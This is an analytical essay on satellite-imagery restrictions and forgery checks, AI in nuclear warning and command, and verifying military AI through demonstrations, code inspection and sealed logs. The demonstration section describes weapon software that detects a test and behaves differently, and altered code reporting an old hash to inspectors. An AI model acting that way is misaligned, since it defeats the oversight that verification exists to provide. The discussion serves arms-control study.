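Since 1992, every American operator of commercial imaging satellites has needed a licence from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. A licence provision known as *shutter control* lets the government order the operator to withhold images for national security. Because the order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it is hard to challenge as press censorship. The government has never formally used this power, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

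Under rules the government revised in 2020, restrictions must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The revision also acknowledged that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data. These limits don't apply to a voluntary request, so the government doesn't have to show that the area is as small as possible, and there is no order for a court to review. The government doesn't need an order, because it is the companies' largest customer and Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than half in 2025.

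American law has a separate rule for satellite images of Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 bars American companies from selling images of the country that are more detailed than those available from foreign sellers. Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* criticises the amendment from a Palestinian perspective. US regulators relaxed the limit from two metres to 40 centimetres in 2020, more because foreign companies had begun to sell sharper images than because of two decades of complaints.

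In March 2025, while pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia, the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing and aid, and suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial imagery bought by the US government. Access returned within days. A ceasefire mission that monitored the front through the same US account would have lost its imagery on the same day, for reasons unrelated to the ceasefire. Companies such as Vantor saw more interest in national satellites and data streams as other governments sought to avoid the same dependence. Ukraine has also sought to restrict imagery itself. In May 2024 it announced an agreement with unnamed companies to limit sales of images of its territory, because Russia could use them.

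### Buying elsewhere

When Planet's images were no longer available, reporters bought from Airbus in France, which charges a few hundred dollars for a high-resolution image, and from resellers in Germany, Australia and South Korea. They also used the EU's free Copernicus programme, which has both radar satellites (Sentinel-1) and optical ones (Sentinel-2). The *New York Times* used Copernicus data to trace the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, used the radar data to map probable damage across Iran and the Gulf.

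These substitutes have gaps. A customer who buys single pictures has to know where to look, whereas Planet's daily coverage let reporters notice things nobody had told them about. Copernicus images, at 10 metres a pixel, also lack fine detail. According to HeadTopics' *Satelliti e Iran*, Joseph Clark of *The Economist* gave the example of counting people at aid distribution points in Gaza, which is impossible with Copernicus data, however it is processed.

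European governments restrict satellite images as well. In July 2026, after a formal American request, the Council of the EU delayed Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours, according to *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman* (2026), a notice from a Ukrainian government space centre. The decision later disappeared from the EU's Official Journal. *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026) then reported a similar, unannounced delay. Bellingcat compared when the satellites took each image with when users could download it. Images of the two halves of Hebron taken on 26 October, for example, became available at different times. On 5 November the European Commission confirmed that restrictions existed but would not name the places, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026).

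Delaying the release of satellite images is a fairly sensible measure, but keeping the delay secret is the worst way to do it. Anyone with a spreadsheet can discover the delay, as Bellingcat did, and until then users may think a missing image means no ships were there.

### Faked pictures

The easiest way to fake satellite evidence is to put a false date on a real picture, which doesn't require AI. In July 2014, four days after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry showed satellite pictures of Ukrainian air-defence launchers. Bellingcat compared the vegetation in those pictures with that in commercial pictures of the same fields and concluded that the Russian ones were weeks older than the ministry claimed.

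A forger can also add a crater to a genuine image or generate the whole scene. In *Deep Fake Geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues used an AI model to fill the street plan of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington, with buildings and greenery in the style of Seattle and of Beijing. The results looked like ordinary satellite images.

Brookings (2026) describes such fakes in the Iran war, when false footage flooded social media after 28 February, including satellite pictures that supposedly showed damage to American bases in the Gulf. Some of the footage was recycled and some was wholly generated. To estimate the scale, Brookings counted the notes that users of X attach to contested posts. More than 5,000 notes written since the start of the war mentioned AI, and in the preceding two months about one note in twelve did so. The notes cover all kinds of pictures and video, and they are unverified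 accusations. Some were probably wrong, because people also dismiss real pictures as AI when they dislike them. Brookings cites researchers who documented investigators using supposed AI detectors to deny that authentic images were real.

In a crisis, a false accusation of forgery can do as much harm as a forgery. If the north publishes a real picture of a bombed barracks and the southern public believes it is fake, southern leaders will find it hard to apologise.

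### Four checks and what gets past them

A satellite's computer could hash each raw image file together with the time, orbital position and camera angle, then sign the hash with a secret key kept on board. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that nobody had changed the file or its date since. A forger would need to steal the key or control the satellite, as a government could with its own. The signature also wouldn't show whether the scene was staged, so a picture of inflatable decoy tanks could still have a valid signature.

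Companies also straighten, sharpen and crop raw pictures before selling them, and each change breaks the original signature. A *chain of custody* records each change, with a new signature from whoever made it. This exposes edits by outsiders, but not a false edit by an authorised employee. The record is also easily lost. Screenshots don't include it, and Brookings notes that users can strip the metadata on which X partly relies to identify AI-generated war videos. Most genuine pictures online will therefore have no valid record, so a missing one is little reason for suspicion.

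*Comparison with a second satellite* requires no cooperation from the source. Reporters at the *Washington Post* used it to check satellite images that Iran had published of more than a hundred strikes on sites of the United States and its partners. According to CJR, the reporters compared them with the latest Planet images they could get and with lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, and the Iranian images appeared to be genuine. Using these and older Planet images, which showed ten more damaged structures, the reporters counted 217 damaged structures and 11 damaged pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

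This check has limits. A three-metre hole in a roof fills 100 pixels in a 30-centimetre picture but less than a tenth of one pixel from Sentinel-2, so a careful forger could add a hole too small to check against Sentinel-2 images. If the second satellite passes two days later, the owner may have repaired the roof or towed away the wreck. Comparing pictures also won't expose a decoy, because both satellites will photograph it. The method also needs a second picture, which the restrictions of 2026 made much harder to get. Evan Hill, one of the *Post* reporters, would have needed newer pictures from Planet to be fully confident.

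*Shadows and terrain* offer a check on a single picture. An object of height $h$ on flat ground casts a shadow of length

$$L = \frac{h}{\tan e}$$

where $e$ is the height of the sun above the horizon, which anyone can calculate for a given place and time. If the sun stood at 50 degrees when the satellite passed, a 12-metre hangar should cast a shadow of about 10 metres. A shadow of 17 metres would mean a sun at 35 degrees, so the time, the date or the hangar must be wrong. Analysts can also compare ridges, roads and river banks with older pictures. These checks catch crude composites and many false dates, but shadows at the same hour are almost identical on 1 May and 12 August, because both dates are equally far from the June solstice. They also miss a flat scorch mark painted onto a genuine picture, whose other shadows are all correct. A forger with mapping software can do the same trigonometry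 as the analyst.

The checks work best together, because a forger then has to get past several different checks. A decoy passes the signature check but may look wrong in a radar image. None of the checks helps against a real image with a misleading caption, or against a company that publishes only the images its main customer likes.

### A neutral archive

One response would be an archive in a neutral country that received images from providers in several states, released them after an agreed delay and published the error rates of any software it ran on them. No such archive exists. The closest attempt is Common Space, a non-profit that wants its own satellite for journalists and aid workers. According to CJR, it would need a base outside American control, rules against misuse and a lot of money to stay independent. The International Charter "Space and Major Disasters" is an encouraging precedent.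 American, European, Russian, Chinese and Indian agencies have supplied images under it after floods and earthquakes, though they have no reason to fear what such images will show.

The length of the delay is the hardest thing to agree on. Strick's 72 hours and Lair's two weeks don't overlap, so any single delay would be either too long to inform the debate or too short for military commanders. Geoawesome, a site on mapping technology, makes a similar point about the EU's 24-hour delay, which makes Copernicus less useful for fast events but preserves its value for later documentation. An archive with a 14-day delay would not have helped on the morning after the Minab strike, but it would have been valuable to every inquiry since.

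The archive could still help in the first hours. Each provider would deposit a hash of every picture on the day it was taken, as with the activity logs described earlier. If two governments disputed a strike, the archive's staff could answer a narrow question, such as whether a hospital at certain coordinates still had its roof, without releasing the picture. They should refuse to answer such questions about military bases, because an attacker could use the answer to decide whether to fire again. The archive should also publish the delay and the area it covers, since users will work both out anyway.

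Using providers from several countries protects the archive only if they don't all withhold their pictures at the same time. If each of three providers had a 50% chance of withholding pictures in a crisis, and they decided independently, all three would do so in one crisis out of eight. An American and a European provider are not independent, as the Gulf of Oman case showed. A Chinese or Indian provider would add more protection. Washington would trust its pictures less, but the archive could check them as the *Post* checked Iran's. Contracts can't stop a licensing state from ordering its companies to withhold pictures. However, the archive could require each provider to report every pass for which it deposited nothing, so that other states would at least see where a blackout began and who imposed it.

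Published error rates would be useful in a fairly simple way. Suppose software examines a town of 10,000 buildings after a bombardment in which 100 collapsed. It detects 80% of the collapsed buildings and wrongly flags 2% of the intact ones. It will flag 278 buildings, and a headline with that number would exaggerate the damage almost threefold. A reader who knows the share of collapsed buildings it detects, $s$, and the share of intact ones it flags, $f$, can correct the total:

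$$\text{collapsed} \approx \frac{\text{flagged} - f \times \text{all buildings}}{s - f} = \frac{278 - 200}{0.78} = 100$$

The correction gives the right total but doesn't identify which 100 buildings collapsed. It is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the software wrongly flags 2.5% of intact buildings in this town, perhaps because the roofs are unusual, it will flag about 328 buildings, and the formula will give 163 collapses instead of 100. The archive would therefore have to measure its error rates separately for each sensor and type of town, by checking a random sample of buildings against sharper images. It should publish the rates for collapsed buildings but withhold those for camouflaged vehicles, because armies in the region would use them to hide their vehicles better.

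## Measures for nuclear command and missile warning

A warning of nuclear attack gives governments only minutes to respond. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. Nuclear command, control and communications systems detect such an attack, let leaders confer and carry their orders to the forces. Their designers face what *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) calls the "always/never" dilemma, which is that the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise.

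### Where AI could enter

Suppose the northern and southern states from the earlier examples both have nuclear missiles, and a northern satellite detects a flash of heat in the south. *Sensing* software classifies the flash as a missile, a space rocket or a fire. *Assessment* software compares the satellite data with radar tracks and estimates how many missiles are coming and where they will land. *Advice* software ranks the president's possible responses. *Communication* software routes the president's order and reports which units have received it. The last step is *launch*, when a crew or a machine releases the weapon.

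A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch does not cover earlier steps such as missile warning. If warning software wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and the president orders retaliation, a human has controlled the launch but still started a nuclear war by mistake.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. Missile tests provide some real examples, but they do not look like a mass attack with jamming and decoys. Missile warning is also an extreme case of the false-alarm problem with rare targets, since every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false.

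### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a treaty, define "human control" or provide any way to verify compliance. The statement covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

The earlier Western commitments are broader. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a "human in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use. In a joint paper that year, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons. Because both promises include "informing", they also cover the steps before a decision, although each government decides for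 itself which actions are "critical".

| Step | Example | Does the 2024 US-Chinese wording apply? | Does the 2022 Western wording apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Software labels a heat flash as a missile | No | Yes, if the label is critical to the decision |
| Assessment | Software reports 200 missiles | No | Yes |
| Advice | Software ranks the possible responses | No | Yes |
| Communication | Software routes the order | No | Yes, if the routing is critical to carrying it out |
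| Launch | A crew or a machine releases the weapon | To the decision, but arguably not to its execution | Yes |

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", shows how little the narrower wording rules out. Accounts of the system differ, but according to *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (Kahn 2022), it passed launch authority to junior officers if it detected a nuclear attack and the leadership fell silent. The officers still had to decide whether to launch, so on this account Perimeter would arguably comply with the 2024 statement.

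Two years before that statement, Kahn had proposed a joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers. She argued that it would require no concessions, since human control was already standard practice. For the same reason, such a promise changes little at first, but it could matter later if a general staff wants to automate part of the warning system, because officials who object could point to a public commitment. Governments can also quietly drop the wording. The first version of the US-led Political Declaration, in February 2023, asked all its supporters to make the broader nuclear promise, but the revised November 2023 version left it out.

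### The votes at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, report that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against.

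The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and communications systems* (2025) goes further than the 2024 statement. It demands human control and oversight of the command systems as a whole. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they put the policies into practice. It also calls for confidence-building measures.

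France, Britain and the United States thus voted against a text that largely repeats their own promise. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American vote to the Trump administration's general opposition to international rules on AI. The US delegation said that a companion resolution on military AI risked creating a "global governance regime". The nuclear resolution also ties human control to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may have lost it votes. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the session's nuclear texts, the three governments called the Non-Proliferation Treaty the foundation for disarmament. But that treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

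India told the General Assembly in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the US-Chinese statement, this statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and mentioned early-warning systems among the risks, the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

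### When the human sees only a summary

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles. He also knew the system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably misled the satellites.

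Petrov could dismiss the alarm because he could see how many missiles the system was reporting and compare that with other evidence. If his screen had shown only "attack, 97% confidence", he would have had the same authority but much less reason to use it. American officers had similar access on 9 November 1979, when training data on a live computer falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. They checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

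Human control is of little use unless the duty officer has a realistic chance of discovering that the machine is wrong. A useful pledge of human control would guarantee the officer access to the sensor readings behind an AI summary and to at least one source that the same software has not processed. It would also protect officers who report doubts and specify how any time saved by AI will be used. If a government responds to faster assessments by planning to launch earlier, the officer gains no time to check them.

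People can also distrust a machine too much. In an exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players had more confidence in advice from humans than from machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that people will trust a technology too much while it is new and too little once it has improved. Acting on a false warning is worse than dismissing a real one, because it starts a nuclear war, while a state that dismisses a real warning can still retaliate if its submarines or mobile missiles survive. Governments confident that their forces would survive can therefore wait before responding.

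### Announcing a launch

Launch notices prevent one kind of false alarm because the other side knows to expect a missile on its screens. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. Each notice, sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. It remains valid for four days so that bad weather does not require a new one. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

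More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002. They promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to publish a yearly outline of their missile and space programmes. The code is voluntary, sets no fixed notice period and leaves out cruise missiles. China, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea have not joined. China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement but has no such agreement with the United States. It did give the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon called the warning a step in the right direction.

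India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan. The agreement did not cover cruise missiles, and a state can't announce an accident in advance. India published an explanation two days later. States need a crisis channel as well as launch notices to deal with accidental launches.

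### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been meant to begin an attack by exploding high above Russia and blinding its radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket flew away from Russia and fell into the sea near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

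Norway had announced the launch to Russia and other countries in December 1994, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to a serious mistake. An attack seemed unlikely because relations with Washington were fairly good at the time, but the same failure to pass on the notice could have done much more harm in a tense year.

A notice from one foreign ministry to another has to pass through several offices before it reaches a radar station. If five offices handle it and each forwards it 95% of the time, the chance that it arrives is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. A better procedure would also send the notice directly to the warning command and require that command to confirm that the crews on duty have it.

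Software could then compare each radar track with the announced time, launch site and direction. This is one of the safer uses of automation in a warning system, since a person can easily check the match. An attacker could still announce a test as cover for an attack. The software should therefore treat a notice as explaining only one missile on one path, and raise the alarm as usual if a second missile appears or the first one turns.

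### A warning centre that never opened

In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together around the clock and exchange data on missile launches from both countries' warning systems. Officers from the two countries had already staffed a temporary centre at a base in Colorado over the New Year, in case the date change to 2000 caused computers to raise false alarms. During that time, the temporary centre detected Russian short-range missiles fired in the war in Chechnya.

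The Moscow centre never opened. The governments first disagreed over taxes and over liability for accidents, and later over missile defence.

Such a centre could have helped in 1995, because the Russian officers could have asked the Americans where the rocket had taken off and learned that it came from a known launch site on land. It would help least with an alarm about an American attack, because the Americans would report that they saw nothing whether or not their country had launched. It would be more useful when a third country fires a missile, since neither Washington nor Moscow would normally gain by misleading the other about it.

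A revived centre could also collect records of real launches that both countries had detected. Engineers on each side could use these records to test whether their warning software mistakes a research rocket for an attack. The records would have to be limited to little more than the time, place and direction of each launch, because more detailed data would reveal how well the sensors work. An online exchange might avoid the disputes over taxes and buildings, but the officers would not get to know each other.

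### Finding missiles that move

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. In a crisis, the trucks leave their garages and move around or hide, so that an attacker does not know where to aim. If an attacker last saw a launcher a time $t$ ago, and the launcher can drive at speed $v$ in any direction, the area in which it could be is

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

A launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within an area of about 35 square kilometres after five minutes, or about 1,260 square kilometres after 30 minutes. If one nuclear warhead disables every launcher within three kilometres, it would cover about four-fifths of the smaller area, but covering the larger one would take at least 45 warheads.

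Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and some can pick out moving vehicles. If each satellite gets two useful looks at a region a day, viewing it every five minutes, or 288 times a day, requires at least 144 well-spaced satellites. Launching that many is now feasible. The US National Reconnaissance Office said in 2025 that it had launched more than 200 satellites in about two years, although their capabilities are secret. AI could search the images every few minutes, which no human staff could do, and combine the results with data from drones and intercepted radio signals to follow a launcher from one sensor to the next. Sensors on the seabed might similarly detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters.

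Such tracking would be dangerous even if nobody used it to attack. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has reason to launch them as soon as it receives a warning, or to let local commanders decide when to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Better tracking by one country could therefore lead another to automate its warning system.

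The five-minute figure understates the attacker's difficulty because the launcher keeps moving while the missile is in the air. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the last picture was five minutes old at launch, the launcher could be anywhere in about 1,710 square kilometres. The attacker would have to correct the missile's aim in flight, fire from much closer or hit the launcher while it is parked.

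The defender can also hide launchers in tunnels and forests, move them between satellite passes, jam radars, and deploy cheap decoys. If software cannot distinguish 50 real launchers from 150 decoys, the attacker has to treat all 200 as targets.

An attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. If it has a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, and on average five survive. With only ten launchers, the chance rises to 35%, so a small arsenal like North Korea's is much more vulnerable. The outcomes may not be independent, because an attacker who had broken into the launchers' radio network might find them all at once.

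The historical evidence is mixed on how well mobile missiles and submarines can be tracked. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers with no confirmed kills. But in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that American intelligence had been much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars believed. Large arsenals are probably safe from complete destruction for some time, but their owners can't be sure how well a rival is tracking them and may act on their fears.

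A promise not to track mobile missiles would be almost impossible to check, because nobody can see what a rival's software looks for in images. States could keep drones and underwater sensors out of submarine patrol areas, but they would first have to reveal where those areas are. The roof openings under the INF Treaty are a better model because they made it possible to count missiles without tracking them.

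### Uncrewed platforms, past failures and warning satellites

Kahn also proposes that nuclear-armed states keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones. Without a crew, a bomber could stay in the air much longer and a submarine could stay at sea for years, which might make a government feel safer. But there would be nobody on board to question a strange order or deal with a fault. A rival could also pick up a lost nuclear drone, as a Chinese ship picked up an American underwater drone in 2016.

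The US Air Force has said that its B-21 bomber, which can fly with or without a crew, will carry nuclear weapons only with a crew on board. Russia is the main obstacle to a ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms because of Poseidon, its nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Putin announced a Poseidon test in October 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls Poseidon more a torpedo than a platform, and Russia could use the same argument to claim that the ban did not apply.

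Any ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed craft would have to exempt ballistic missiles, which also fly without a crew. One solution is to ban craft from *patrolling* with a nuclear weapon unless a person is on board. Russia's Poseidon torpedo could then not wait off a foreign coast for months, although a submarine crew could still fire it on orders. Outsiders would struggle to check the rule for a bomber like the B-21, because a satellite can't show whether anyone is in the cockpit. A pledge by the other nuclear powers might still be worthwhile without Russia, since it is easier to give up a weapon before building it.

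Exchanging lessons from past warning failures would require much less trust. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 are already public, as is one from June 1980, when a faulty chip made American screens show a changing number of incoming missiles. Engineers from rival states could turn these cases into shared tests. The tests might check whether a program flags a missile count that keeps changing for no physical reason, or an attack that satellites report but radars do not detect. Governments will be more reluctant to discuss recent failures, which may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could still exploit. Starting with retired systems would avoid most of this problem.

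A pledge not to interfere with warning satellites would protect information that helps governments stay calm in a crisis. If several satellites stopped transmitting, their owner might conclude that an attack was about to begin. The 1971 accidents agreement already requires the United States and Russia to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. A pledge would rule out the interference itself. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. More than 150 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for such promises, while Russia and China voted against it.

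The main difficulty is that the same satellites are useful in conventional wars. In January 2020, American warning satellites detected Iranian missiles flying towards the Al Asad air base in Iraq, giving troops there time to take cover. An enemy in a conventional war would have a strong military reason to blind these satellites, and might not realise that the United States would see this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Wehsener and colleagues expect nuclear command systems to become more closely integrated with conventional ones, which would make this kind of inadvertent escalation more likely.

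The pledge would also have to cover cyberattacks. An intruder who feeds false data into the warning software could do as much harm as a missile that destroys the satellite, and the owner might not notice. States could promise not to interfere with the satellites, the ground stations that receive their signals, or the computers that process the data. Secret intrusions would be hard to detect, but a government has its own good reason to stay out of those computers if it knows its rival depends on them to recognise a false alarm.

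## What can be verified about a military AI system

Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that needs an officer's approval to fire may look exactly like one that picks its own targets, and a software update can remove the need for approval overnight. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that the conversion could take no more than flipping a switch in the software. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists who want a ban on such weapons.

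Under the INF Treaty, inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking but permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that trained experts can repeat such a measurement and compare it with an objective standard. No instrument provides a comparable measurement for an AI model, and research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

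African states that buy AI-enabled weapons often cannot independently check the software functions that shape targeting, according to The Future Society, an AI policy organisation. A rival state will normally have even less access to the system than the buyer.

### Promises that leave traces

What the southern state can check depends on the kind of evidence a northern promise leaves behind.

| Kind of promise | Example | Evidence | What the south could establish |
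|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments and exercises | No autonomous drones within 50 kilometres of the border | Aircraft, vehicles, radar tracks | Where drones fly, but not which are autonomous |
| Hardware and data centres | Targeting software runs only at two declared sites | Buildings, cooling plant, power lines, chip sales | Where the large sites are, but not what each program is for |
| Test procedures | Every new model is tested in snow and fog | Test ranges, reports, staff | That tests took place, but not that the tested version is in service |
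| Software | No drone contains code that can select a target | Files that the owner can copy, change or delete in minutes | Very little, except in parts the north opens |
| Human decisions | An officer approves every target | Orders and screen recordings, if somebody keeps them | That someone gave a command, but not how carefully |

The promises that would most reassure a neighbour are near the bottom of the table, where the evidence is weakest. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years, because the weapons move around and armed forces keep their details secret.

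That rating applies to detailed rules on how a weapon behaves. Negotiators can sometimes replace these with rules about something visible. Gubrud and Altmann note, for example, that inspectors could easily check a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, since most would have no room for a crew. But such rules also forbid harmless systems. A rule keeping every drone 50 kilometres from the border would be fairly easy to check by radar, but it would also ground the north's search-and-rescue drones.

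### Watching a demonstration

In a demonstration, the north flies a drone in front of southern officers and cuts its radio link so they can see how it responds. This gives them evidence that one drone, with the software it carried that day, behaved as declared in those conditions.

Trials can prove that a drone is able to do something, such as fly out to sea when it loses its link, but not that it is unable to do something. A drone that waits for an order in 20 trials may have another mode in which it does not wait. Even if it has no such mode, 20 trials without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence.

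Software can also detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The military equivalent is to compare the demonstration with the radar tracks of real encounters that the south would be recording anyway over the following months.

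Visitors can make a staged demonstration more informative by choosing the drone from those parked outside and drawing the scenario by lot. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep parts of their own tests secret, so that nobody can prepare a system to pass them. So far, there seems to be no public case of a state showing a rival how its autonomous weapons fail.

### Opening one part of the drone

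Managed access is inspection under rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to the commitment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. This works because the inspectors are looking for chemicals, which remain in the pipes after the computers are logged off. Inspectors of an AI system need to examine the computers themselves, so the same rules would hide the evidence along with the secrets.

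*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests a way to check whether AI controls a drone's weapons. The host divides the drone's systems into closed "quarantine zones", such as the operating system, and open "verification zones", such as the system that releases the weapons. Inspectors assume that AI runs in the quarantine zones. They read the code in the verification zones and trace every route by which a command can reach the weapon. The drone passes if every route leads back to a human, but if any route starts in a quarantine zone, inspectors cannot rule out that AI controls the weapon. A short program called a checkpoint rejects any command to the weapon that does not come from a human, so inspectors can study that program instead of the whole system.

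Gubrud and Altmann called it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option. Mittelsteadt's design partly avoids this problem by allowing the option to exist as long as it has no connection to the trigger. But most current drones are not built with separable parts, and Mittelsteadt expects states to make the necessary changes only gradually, as they develop new systems.

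The design also has a weakness that better engineering would not remove. Mittelsteadt would allow some checkpoints to accept target coordinates from an AI program while blocking its command to fire. An officer could then approve whatever the program proposed, and the drone would still pass inspection. The inspection shows who can order the drone to fire. If the two states also wanted to know who chose the target, they would have to inspect the planning software, which on a system like Maven would mean revealing much of what its owner most wants to hide.

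A less intrusive inspection looks only for AI chips near the weapon. In 2021, Mittelsteadt cited a McKinsey estimate that specialised chips would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years. But AI circuits have since become common in ordinary phones and cameras, so finding one on a drone is weak evidence that the drone uses AI for military purposes. An ordinary processor can also run a small model, so the absence of an AI chip doesn't rule out AI.

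Any inspection may be out of date by the next morning. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests that inspectors store a hash of the code and compare it with a new one on their next visit. A different hash shows that the code has changed, but not whether the change made the drone more autonomous or fixed a fault in the fuel gauge. An army that updates its drones every month would produce 12 mismatches a year. The inspectors also need their own device to read the drone's memory, because if they relied on the drone to report its own hash, altered software could return the old one.

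### Sealing the log

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking individual attacks afterwards instead of inspecting the software. When an officer orders a drone to fire, the console stores the pictures on the screen, a video of the officer's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the officer and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A small device on the console, which they call a "glass box" because its design is public, computes a hash of the record and adds the time. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash.

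A toy example shows what the hash adds. Suppose a northern officer orders an attack at 06:12 on target 31, and the officer's number is 7. The console writes the record as 612317. The rule for the hash is to square the record, divide by 9,973 and keep the remainder:

$$612317^2 \bmod 9973 = 5821$$

The north gives the southern officials the hash 5821 and keeps the record to itself. After a dispute, someone in the north changes the record to 612318 to blame officer 8. The new record's hash is 3777, not 5821, so the south knows that the record was changed.

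The toy rule is far too weak for real use, because a forger would need only seconds to find another record, such as 622290, that also gives 5821. Real hash functions have so many possible results that nobody can find a match in practice. Mittelsteadt put all 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through SHA-256, a common hash function, and got a string of 64 characters.

Short records can be guessed from their hashes, even with SHA-256. If a record contains only the minute of an attack, one of 100 targets and one of ten officers, there are just 1.44 million possible records for each day. The south could hash them all in seconds, find the matches and learn about every northern attack without asking the north to open its records. The north can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing that number only when it opens the record. Gubrud and Altmann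 expected stolen hashes to be useless gibberish, which is reasonable for records that contain video, since nobody could guess every pixel.

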